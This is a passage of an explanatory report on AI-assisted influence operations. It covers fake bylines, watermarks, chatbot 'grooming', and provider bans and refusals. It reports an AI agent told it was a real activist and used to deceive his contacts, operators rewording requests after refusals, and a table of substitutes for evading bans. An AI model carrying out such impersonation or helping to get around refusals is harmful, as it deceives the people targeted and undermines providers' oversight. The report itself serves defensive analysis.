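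One batch is still weak evidence. The seven tweets had different wording, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so the operator may have saved the best one for the biggest account. Follower counts don't explain the whole gap, since the large account had about 725 times as many followers as the small one but over 2,600 times as many views. Timing, shares by other accounts or X's recommendation system could explain the rest. The batch also contained no tweets by human writers, so it can't show whether AI text does better or worse than theirs. X could test this by comparing AI-written and other posts from the same accounts over several months.

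### Getting into real news outlets

An operator without a large following can try to reach a news outlet's readers instead. The campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader, tried this in Argentina. OpenAI named it "Trolling Stone" because its accounts also heckled the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had published an unflattering article about him.

The campaign's users translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Some went to Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets and were all registered within two days in October 2025. A few appeared on real Argentine news sites. On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit a supposed refutation of the magazine's article. It appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and the campaign's accounts linked to it in their complaints about *Rolling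 Stone*. The placement gave the commenters something respectable to cite, even if few people read it on the news sites. OpenAI couldn't establish how the outlets came to accept the articles.

A second operation, "No Bell", named after an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, placed long articles on African news websites. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His name was on 53 articles online. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, so the news sites were its more successful channel. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, the same as "Trolling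 Stone".

In both operations, somebody removed the em dashes from the model's text, apparently to make it look less like AI writing. This left a garbled sentence in an article published on one Ghanaian website. An editor who read the article closely should have noticed the error, whoever wrote the piece.

### The seven fake journalists

The best-documented case of placement is "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. It used at least seven invented journalists, most of them supposedly American, to place almost 100 articles about the war between the United States and Iran and related subjects. The articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets that published them, while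 Сизов's *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on The Washington Post's reporting, gives at least 20.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to prepare each submission. They gave it an English draft and asked how well the draft met a particular outlet's guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators had approved them, wrote an email pitching the article to the editor. The operators also had it write a professional biography for one of the articles' authors, Michael Harrison. Harrison had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook, so an editor who searched for his name would have found several profiles that seemed to confirm one another. Each published article then served as another credential for the next pitch.

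| Step | What the AI provider could do | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a draft to suit an outlet | Refuse or ban the account | Nobody outside the operation sees this work |
| Inventing the author | Refuse the biography; mark a generated photograph | An editor who checks the author's identity |
| Pitching the article | Refuse to write the email | The editor who receives it |
| Accepting the article | Warn the outlet, if the provider has already identified the operation | The editor |
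| Reprinting it elsewhere | Warn the other outlets | Each outlet's editor |
| Sharing it on social media | Give the platform the names of the accounts | The outlet or the platform |

A provider could refuse to help with the first three steps, but many honest journalists who write in a second language also want help with an editor's guidelines or a covering email. In this case, the users wrote their instructions in Persian and had bypassed OpenAI's block on access from Iran, which made the activity more suspicious than the drafts alone would have.

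The later steps depend on editors. In September 2026, *The Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, published a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" on the cost of the war. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, a small Oregon organisation that distributes opinion articles and had supplied the paper for years. He found the column thoughtful and, because he trusted PeaceVoice, didn't check who Hoskins was.

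An article can spread to several outlets this way after one fails to check its author. *Іран використовує ШІ для дискредитації США* (Сизов, 2026) traces another Hoskins article, about the business interests of Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner. PeaceVoice published it on 12 June, and the left-wing magazine *CounterPunch* and the website *LA Progressive* ran it over the following days. If PeaceVoice had discovered that Hoskins didn't exist, it could have kept the article from reaching its subscribers, though the operators could still have pitched it to the other outlets directly.

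Some of the evidence against Hoskins was public. His biography called him an American freelance writer, but X showed that his account connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram showed that his account there was based in Iran. Location data can mislead because people travel and use VPNs, but this mismatch would have justified a video call. Meta removed his Instagram account in August, a month before the Florida column appeared. That didn't stop the placement because the newspaper had received the column from PeaceVoice.

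After OpenAI contacted PeaceVoice, the organisation tightened its existing ban on AI-written submissions. The ban addresses only part of the problem, because an operator with a competent human writer could comply with it and still invent the author. A real person who uses ChatGPT to correct her English might also break it. Checking writers' identities would have dealt with fake authors more directly. Editors can do this privately, so a dissident with good reasons to use a pseudonym could still publish under one.

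Fake contributors existed before language models. In 2016 and 2017, Russian military intelligence placed articles in Western outlets under the name "Alice Donovan". Models help writers with poor English and let them quickly adapt a draft for many outlets, but no published comparison shows how many more articles editors accept as a result.

Publication also does not guarantee attention. *Middle East Monitor*, which published at least 21 of the articles, and *Daily Kos* together have more than three million Facebook followers. Yet *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four, one level below "Dark Clark", a Russian operation it exposed at the same time.

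The operation may have done more damage to the outlets than to public opinion. The *Daily Kos* articles appeared in a section where members publish without staff reviewing their posts first. The site's founder, Markos Moulitsas, said members already accused one another of being bots simply because they disagreed, and that an operation like this made the problem worse.

A provider can still help after publication by giving editors a list of names, which saves them from rereading every old submission. *Middle East Monitor* and *Daily Kos* removed the articles once they learned who was behind them, but by then the first article had been online for over a year.

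### Marks that show where an image came from

Providers can also mark images before sending them to users. OpenAI uses two marks, C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark, which fail in different ways. With C2PA, the software that makes an image signs a record of its origin with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed the record and whether the signed material has changed. But a website may strip the metadata from an uploaded image, and a screenshot creates a new file without the record.

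Google DeepMind's SynthID uses an encoder to make slight changes to an image and a matching decoder to look for their pattern. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports that Google designed the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, so it can remain in a picture that people have reposted several times. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes such watermarks as resisting "most modifications", so some edits may destroy them.

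The author photograph in Hoskins's Florida column carried one of OpenAI's marks, and the company's public checking tool identified it as AI-generated. The newspaper had no reason to suspect the picture, but an editor who routinely checked new contributors' photographs might have caught it. A positive result wouldn't have proved that Hoskins was fake, since real freelancers also use AI to make or improve their portraits, but it would have given the editor a reason to telephone him.

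A mark helps most when an operation presents an image as evidence of an event that never happened. The audience learns less from marks on most other images in influence operations. Readers can see that a comic strip about electricity bills isn't a photograph, and learning that AI drew it doesn't reveal who paid for it. It also doesn't show that the strip is part of an influence operation, because charities and political parties use the same tools.

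Watermark detection now covers more AI models, but it still has gaps. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that Google was opening its SynthID detector to everyone. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detector recognises images from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia models and can show which part of a partly edited picture carries the watermark. Apple's models are due to follow, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). But *Google Opens SynthID AI Detection to the Public* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Kling among the image generators whose output doesn't carry the watermark, and Voss notes that the detector misses most images from open-source models.

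An operator who knows this can choose a generator that doesn't mark its images, and loses little by doing so if the pictures are good enough. The Takaichi campaign's cartoons apparently came from a model that OpenAI didn't run. As more companies adopt the marks, people may start to treat an unmarked image as genuine, which would help anyone whose tool doesn't add marks.

Text is harder to mark. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, is separate from the marks in its images. It works through the model's choice of words, without hidden characters or odd punctuation. Over a whole passage, those choices form a pattern that a detector can find even after some edits. A tweet has too few words to show much of a pattern, and a translation replaces the words altogether. The marks would also have been of limited use to the editors in the Iranian case, because OpenAI's public tool supports images, audio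 files and PDFs, and an emailed article usually arrives as ordinary text.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them. People who use AI to make a deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person, object or event) must generally disclose that it is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

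These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give providers until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. As of early December, it is too soon to tell whether the law has made marking more common, although OpenAI already describes its text watermark as a way to comply.

The law is likely to have more effect on companies than on operators. A covert consultancy won't label its own propaganda, and someone running an open-weight model privately can often switch off the code that adds a watermark. The exception for reviewed text also leaves a gap for operators who place articles in the press. If a European editor had reviewed one of the Hoskins columns and taken responsibility for it, the newspaper wouldn't have had to label it as AI-generated. The exception makes sense for honest newsrooms, which would otherwise have to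 label every article a model helped draft, but it relies on the editor noticing what Adlerstein missed.

### Planted stories in chatbot answers

An AI company directly controls one channel, the answers its own assistant gives. If an operator gets a false story into those answers, the company distributes it to people who never visited the operator's website.

Researchers became concerned about this mainly because of the Pravda network. This group of about 150 websites republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few human visitors and were awkward to read, so the group suggested that they might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models. It called this tactic "LLM grooming",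 after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

Planted stories can reach an AI assistant's answers in two ways. A developer may include the articles in a model's training data, where their influence is diffuse and hard to remove later. Or the assistant may search the web to answer a user's question, find a planted page and summarise it. The second route works within hours of publication, but the company can block it quickly by removing the page from its search results.

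NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone openly trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no real answer.

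A study published later that year found much less cause for concern. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues examined 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. Most of these references appeared in answers to questions on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers argue that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explain the results better than successful grooming does.

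Much of the difference comes from the questions. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for help in spreading it, whereas the academic study came closer to testing what a curious user would see. If neutral questions in NewsGuard's audit had produced false answers only 5% of the time, and the other two kinds of prompt 47% of the time, the overall rate would still have been 33%, because (5 + 47 + 47)/3 = 33. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that the two headline figures needn't contradict each other.

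The choice of claims and chatbots matters too. NewsGuard started from stories the network was known to have pushed, which makes a data void more likely, and tested more than twice as many chatbots as the academic study. The results are closer on how often answers referred to the network. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to false stories on Pravda sites, while 8% of answers in the academic study referred to the network.

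The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, reported a similar effect of wording in October 2025. It asked four chatbots 300 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of the answers. The rate was roughly a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for prompts seeking material to support a pro-Russian view. However, citing a state outlet isn't the same as endorsing it, and a good answer about Russia's official position may have to cite one.

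NewsGuard's broader August 2025 audit, which covered false claims in the news from several sources, found that chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy therefore came from chatbots answering more often, probably because more of them could now search the web. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem but doesn't make its counts wrong.

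All these figures describe chatbots from 2025, which their makers have since replaced, so they don't measure how often the newest models repeat planted stories. They do suggest that people testing those models should report results for neutral, leading and malicious prompts separately, publish the questions, and distinguish answers that repeat a claim from answers that mention it to correct it.

### Filtering the sources

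The simplest defence is to stop an assistant from using known propaganda sites. A company can exclude the Pravda domains from its training data and search results, or rank them below more reliable sources. It can also have the assistant look for independent confirmation before it states a claim as fact. These measures don't require the company to identify users or refuse questions, so they inconvenience honest users less than a stricter refusal policy would.

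A list of blocked sites needs constant updating, because operators can cheaply register new addresses and copy the old articles to them. Counting the sites that report a claim doesn't help either, since 150 sites repeating one Telegram post are one source. Software can detect copied text, but operators can use a model to reword the article for each site, so a company would have to trace the claim to its origin.

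Articles placed in real outlets are harder to contain. *Middle East Monitor* ran the Iranian operation's articles alongside work by real contributors. An assistant that blocked the whole site would lose the real work too, while one that trusted the site would have accepted Hoskins's articles. Blocking individual articles is more precise, but it's only possible after someone has exposed them.

A filter can also hide legitimate views. Small local outlets, exile publications and new websites often lack the reputation needed to rank well, and an AI company could unintentionally favour one political side through its choice of "reliable" sources. Users would find this hard to notice because they see only the finished answer. Publishing the criteria and letting outlets appeal would help, although detailed criteria would also make it easier for influence operators to meet them.

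Complete exclusion has another drawback. If a user asks whether a story on a Pravda site is true, the assistant may need to read the story to answer. It could treat the site as evidence of what the network published, but not as evidence that the story is true.

The town with the disputed container terminal is a typical data void. The consultancy's fake newspaper might be the only website with twenty articles about lorry traffic and fish stocks, so a resident who asks a chatbot about the terminal could get the consultancy's argument in the chatbot's own words. A blocklist wouldn't help, because nobody has exposed the newspaper yet. It would be better for the chatbot to say that it found only one local source, that it couldn't find out who owns that source, and that the council's planning documents might answer the question.

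## Can safeguards stop AI from running the accounts and talking to people?

If the consultancy's articles about the container terminal attract readers, some residents will reply, and the personas will then have to answer in character. A model can write these answers, but the operator has to keep sending it requests for as long as the conversations last. A refusal or a ban can therefore interrupt an operation that is already running, but it can't undo articles the model has already written.

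### An influence service with more than 100 personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. The operator used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments, kept the personas consistent across both platforms, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the results.

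The option to ignore a post matters because an account that reacts to everything looks automated. When a model only drafts comments, a person still has to decide where each one should go. In this operation, Claude also did much of that work.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that number doesn't measure how many people answered them or changed their minds. No post went viral, but the operator was aiming instead to have the personas promote moderate political views over a long period. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm a link to any government. It found the operator with the help of classifiers and methods that summarise many conversations at once, and banned their account.

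### The parts of such a system

A system like this has a few basic parts, and different companies can interfere with each.

| Part | What it does | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona record | Stores a name, biography, opinions and past posts | Whoever hosts the file, often only the operator |
| Decision step | Compares a new post with the persona and the client's aims, then picks an action | The provider, if the model is hosted |
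| Writing step | Drafts a comment in the persona's voice | The provider, if the model is hosted |
| Posting software | Logs in and carries out the action | The platform |
| Coordination | Collects results and gives the personas new guidance | The provider, if a hosted model does this |

Posting software needs no language model, and the operator could replace the decision step with a simple rule, such as liking every post that mentions a certain politician. The accounts would become more predictable but keep working. Replying sensibly to unpredictable people is much harder without a model or paid staff.

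An operator can also use a model to build software for running accounts, then run that software without the model. Anthropic banned the account behind an election influence platform that targeted Malaysia. It linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators had used the programming tool Claude Code to make dashboards for about 1,000 fake X accounts. Each account went through a warm-up period before joining a campaign, and one request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The ban disabled only the parts of the platform that still needed Claude, such as its system for rewriting news.

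### Why continuous use leaves more to detect

Suppose the consultancy's sixty personas each consider 50 posts a day, with one model request per post. That makes 21,000 requests a week, compared with 140 for an employee who has a model draft 20 comments a day. If each request had a 0.01% chance of exposing the operator, the provider would have an 88% chance of catching the automated system within a week and a 1.4% chance of catching the employee. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. Requests from one system resemble one another, so monitoring that misses the first thousand may miss the rest.

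The content of the requests may be better evidence of an operation than their number. A model choosing an action for a persona usually needs the persona's description, the post and some version of the client's aims. An employee who wants one comment about lorries can leave most of that out. Automated systems also send repetitive requests. Anthropic found operators who had reused the same instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time.

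A shop's customer service system also produces a high volume of similar requests, so that pattern doesn't prove deception. An operator can also split its requests across accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. Continuous use gives a provider more evidence, but the provider still has to recognize that the requests belong to the same operation.

### Nine cases from Anthropic's 2026 report

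Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it considers what AI adds to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it gives no scores for these cases, and its scattered remarks are mostly about scale. The table sorts those remarks under the three headings where they fit.

| Operation | What operators used Claude for, by stage | Anthropic's view of what AI added | Breakout category |
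|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Content: radio scripts and posts. Management: contracts and staff scoring | Depth: automated personnel management | Four |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Content: original and rewritten articles | Scale: automated production of at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Planning: voter targeting. Accounts: control software. Content: rewritten news and false dossiers. Management: dashboards | No direct judgement | Two |
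| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Content: articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Scale: output that would normally take a trained team | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned operations | Planning: manuals and target lists. Personas: systems for creating them. Content: text in six languages | Depth: plans that would otherwise need a fully staffed office | Three |
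| Fake news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League party | Content: headlines, stories and image prompts | Speed and scale: little human oversight after setup | Three |
| Network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | Planning: profiles of people in Iran. Personas: a copy of a real activist. Content: articles and posts. Interaction: live conversations | Scale: output without a person directing each session | Two |
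| Political campaign in Kenya | Content: tweets in batches of 50 | Scale: volume and an authentic appearance | One |
| Emirati operation with about 300 fake influencer accounts | Planning: files on politicians and journalists. Content: reports and UN testimony. Management: briefings for officials | No direct judgement | Three |

Most of these operators used Claude as a writer, programmer or office assistant. Only the network linked to the People's Mojahedin clearly used it to talk to people. Its members had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told the agent in Persian that it was now that person, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, and the network analysed nearly 52,000 archived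 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

The network's Category Two rating doesn't measure the danger to an Iranian who confided in someone pretending to be a friend. A refusal could also be justified here without guessing about politics, because the instructions showed that a real person's contacts would be deceived. Anthropic reports a ban in this case but no refusal.

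Requests for help with a live conversation can also look like translation requests. In a separate surveillance case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in their own dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator was trying to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters. Claude declined several requests, including one for large numbers of fake personas, but the recruitment effort still ran for several days.

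Refusals in the influence cases mostly led operators to change their wording. In the Central African Republic case, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people even though the propaganda continued. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as political defamation, the operators negotiated milder language and carried on.

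Most of the material in the nine cases attracted little or no real engagement, which Anthropic attributes partly to catching operations early. As with the Takaichi campaign, the small audiences are weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The material that reached the most people went through state media, which already had listeners and viewers.

### The warning about AI swarms

Future operations may need far less human direction. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents work across platforms with little human oversight.

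The main fear is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand accounts that seem independent could make a fringe view look popular. Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass a journalist until she withdraws from public life, or test many versions of a message and spread whichever works best. They say these harms are possible, but depend on how platforms reward engagement and moderate content.

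They argue that AI swarms could remove the cost and speed limits of human-run campaigns such as the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But cheaper and faster accounts would not automatically reach a wider audience.

The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already had lasting personas, shared goals and accounts on two platforms. But when Claude Mythos Preview was tested in spring 2026, it still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign and couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the refusal of its safety-trained models to run such campaigns is a better reason for confidence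 than their lack of ability. That reason doesn't extend to other companies' models.

Even a fully independent swarm would need accounts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that platforms' authentication and verification systems still control access to the audience. This limit is firmer on some platforms than others. In the NATO centre's test, X removed far more of the fake accounts than TikTok did. A model could also help accounts avoid removal by making their behaviour less repetitive.

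Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts, which doesn't require judging whether posts are true. They also favour stronger proof that a human is behind an account, but warn that millions of people lack identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may need anonymity. Letting verified users post under pseudonyms would reduce the problem for dissidents.

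### What experiments with agents show

Researchers can't release a swarm of AI agents on a real social network, so several have built artificial ones. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues simulated a network with 10 agents promoting a candidate and 40 playing ordinary users. In one version the promoters knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly voted on strategy.

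When the promoters knew who their teammates were, the share of their re-shares that went to one another's posts rose from 82% to 96%, and voting on strategy brought no further increase. The effect on ordinary agents was smaller. They re-shared each promoter's post 0.75 times on average when the promoters knew only their goal and 1.19 times when the promoters voted on strategy, but they commented no more often, and the promoters' audience didn't become more diverse. The promoters' posts also resembled one another much more than ordinary agents' posts did, which would help a platform find them, though a real operator could tell the agents to vary their wording. Three short runs of each version are too few to support firm conclusions.

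Larger simulations don't necessarily provide better evidence about people. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. It compared each campaign with an otherwise matching run that had no operators, and measured how far the simulated public moved towards the campaign's goal. But the researchers set in advance the rule for how a post changes an agent's beliefs. The system can show how a message travels and which assumptions matter, and the researchers state that it doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

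One simulation casts some doubt on how much influence a crowd of fake accounts has. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that a message from many sources had no reliable advantage over one from fewer sources when AI agents saw it equally often. If people behaved the same way, a swarm of fake accounts would gain mainly by showing them a message more often. The study's findings cover only AI agents, and people may care more than agents do about what their neighbours think.

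*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that mixed people with AI agents. In a game of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and how similar they were. When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement on a description was 8% stronger than in an all-human group. When they made up a third, agreement fell by 23%. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but the group largely adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, in terms of triangles and squares, while groups led by humans described it as a sitting rabbit.

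Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs. The consultancy's sixty personas would reach that share in a neighbourhood discussion with 120 active residents, but would be a negligible share of a national debate. Residents may also be harder to sway, because they care more about their harbour than about the name of a shape. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models, which are open-weight, so an operator could try something similar without a hosted model, though a smaller version had much less influence than a larger one.

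### How well chatbots persuade

The evidence on one-to-one conversation is much stronger because it comes from large experiments with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

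The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The information instruction also lowered accuracy. Under it, 62% of the claims from the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

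Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled humans. In the 2026 experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. It also raised over three times as much extra money for charity as the canvassers did.

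AI's advantage over the debaters depended on speed and length. The models answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. An account posing as a busy nurse would need to keep to much the same limits, because an instant 300-word reply would look suspicious. A covert operation would therefore lose much of AI's persuasive advantage, but it could still hold hundreds of conversations at the level of a trained debater without paying hundreds of debaters.

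The persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A persona that stays in a community for months could try to maintain the effect through repeated conversations, but nobody has yet tested whether that works.

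In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, which suits operations that want to rouse supporters.

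All these participants were paid, and most social media users won't discuss policy with a stranger for nine minutes. The researchers suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle, and a more persuasive model doesn't remove it.

Providers can do little to keep persuasive AI from operators. The experiments used ordinary policy arguments, which honest campaigners also want, and a small open-weight model can be trained to match an older hosted one. In the 2025 study, researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictive model picked one. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

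Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that operators with few resources could use such methods to bypass providers' safeguards. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An operator who copied the method exactly would still depend on a provider, and would need tens of thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured. An open-weight model might pick the replies just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

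## How easily do operators switch tools or return after a ban?

Operators who lose an account with an AI provider still have their staff, their social media accounts and any text they saved. They can continue with another company's hosted model, an open-weight model, human writers, copied text or ordinary software. None of these suits every stage of an operation, and most differ more in the skill they require and the risk of exposure than in price.

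### The five substitutes

Another hosted model is the closest replacement because it can do nearly everything the first one did, from research to weekly reports. It is also cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for that model, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If each comment takes 300 tokens of instructions and 100 of output, 100,000 comments would cost $160 from Moonshot and $320 from Anthropic, or more if the model reasons at length first. The operator needs a new email address, perhaps a VPN, and some time to adapt his instructions. But the new provider also receives his requests and may ban him too.

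Running an open-weight model privately removes that risk but takes more skill, and the best models need expensive hardware. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), which is far too much for a home computer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, or 4 when compressed, and runs on a good laptop. Somebody still has to install it, connect it to the posting software and catch its mistakes.

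Human writers can do any job in an operation, but they are the most expensive substitute and may be hard to find in the right language. China has plenty of them for domestic work. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a network of 20 million part-time volunteers, organised through the Communist Youth League, who comment online. Staff who can write well in foreign languages are much scarcer. Recruiting people also leaves records that can leak. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) reports that RRN, a Kremlin-backed news site, sought help from hundreds of commentators sympathetic to Russia, and that a data hack later exposed their names.

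Operators can fill a website with copied text at almost no cost, as they did for the International Burke Institute. But they can't use copied text to answer a resident's question, and anyone who searches for a sentence from it may find the original.

Ordinary software handles much of the management work. Ohlberg describes a Chinese product, the "Army Dog" commenter management system, that lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points, schedule comments and track them across several sites. An operator with such a system doesn't need a chatbot to organize worksheets.

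For each of the seven stages, at least one substitute is usually good enough:

| Stage | Usually good enough | Money and skill | Main risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and research | A search engine and an analyst, or almost any model | Some staff time | A hosted model's provider sees the plan |
| Accounts and personas | Bought accounts; a small open-weight model for biographies | Little money; weeks to build a convincing history | Platforms spot the accounts |
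| Content production | A small open-weight model for comments; copied text for websites | Very little per item; some technical skill | Leftover model text or traceable originals |
| Placement and reach | Scheduling software, advertisements or paid influencers | Mostly money | Payment records and platform checks |
| Interaction with the audience | A capable open-weight model, or staff fluent in the language | Hardware or wages; skill in staying consistent | Replies that make people suspicious |
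| Management and reporting | Spreadsheets or commenter management software | Little of either | Leaked documents |
| Recovery after a takedown | Backup accounts and copies of websites | Little money if prepared in advance | Reused names, pictures and servers |

An operator who loses access to a model will find it hardest to replace for conversation in a foreign language. Copied text is useless for this, a small model may lose track of the persona, and fluent staff cost money. For most other work, the operator has an adequate replacement within days.

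### "Stop News" and "A2Z"

OpenAI first exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation that appeared to be the work of a marketing company, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described its return. By January 2025, about three months after the first exposure, one of the operation's TikTok accounts was already showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, so the operation wasn't silent for the whole year between the reports. OpenAI doesn't report when the operators opened their new ChatGPT accounts.

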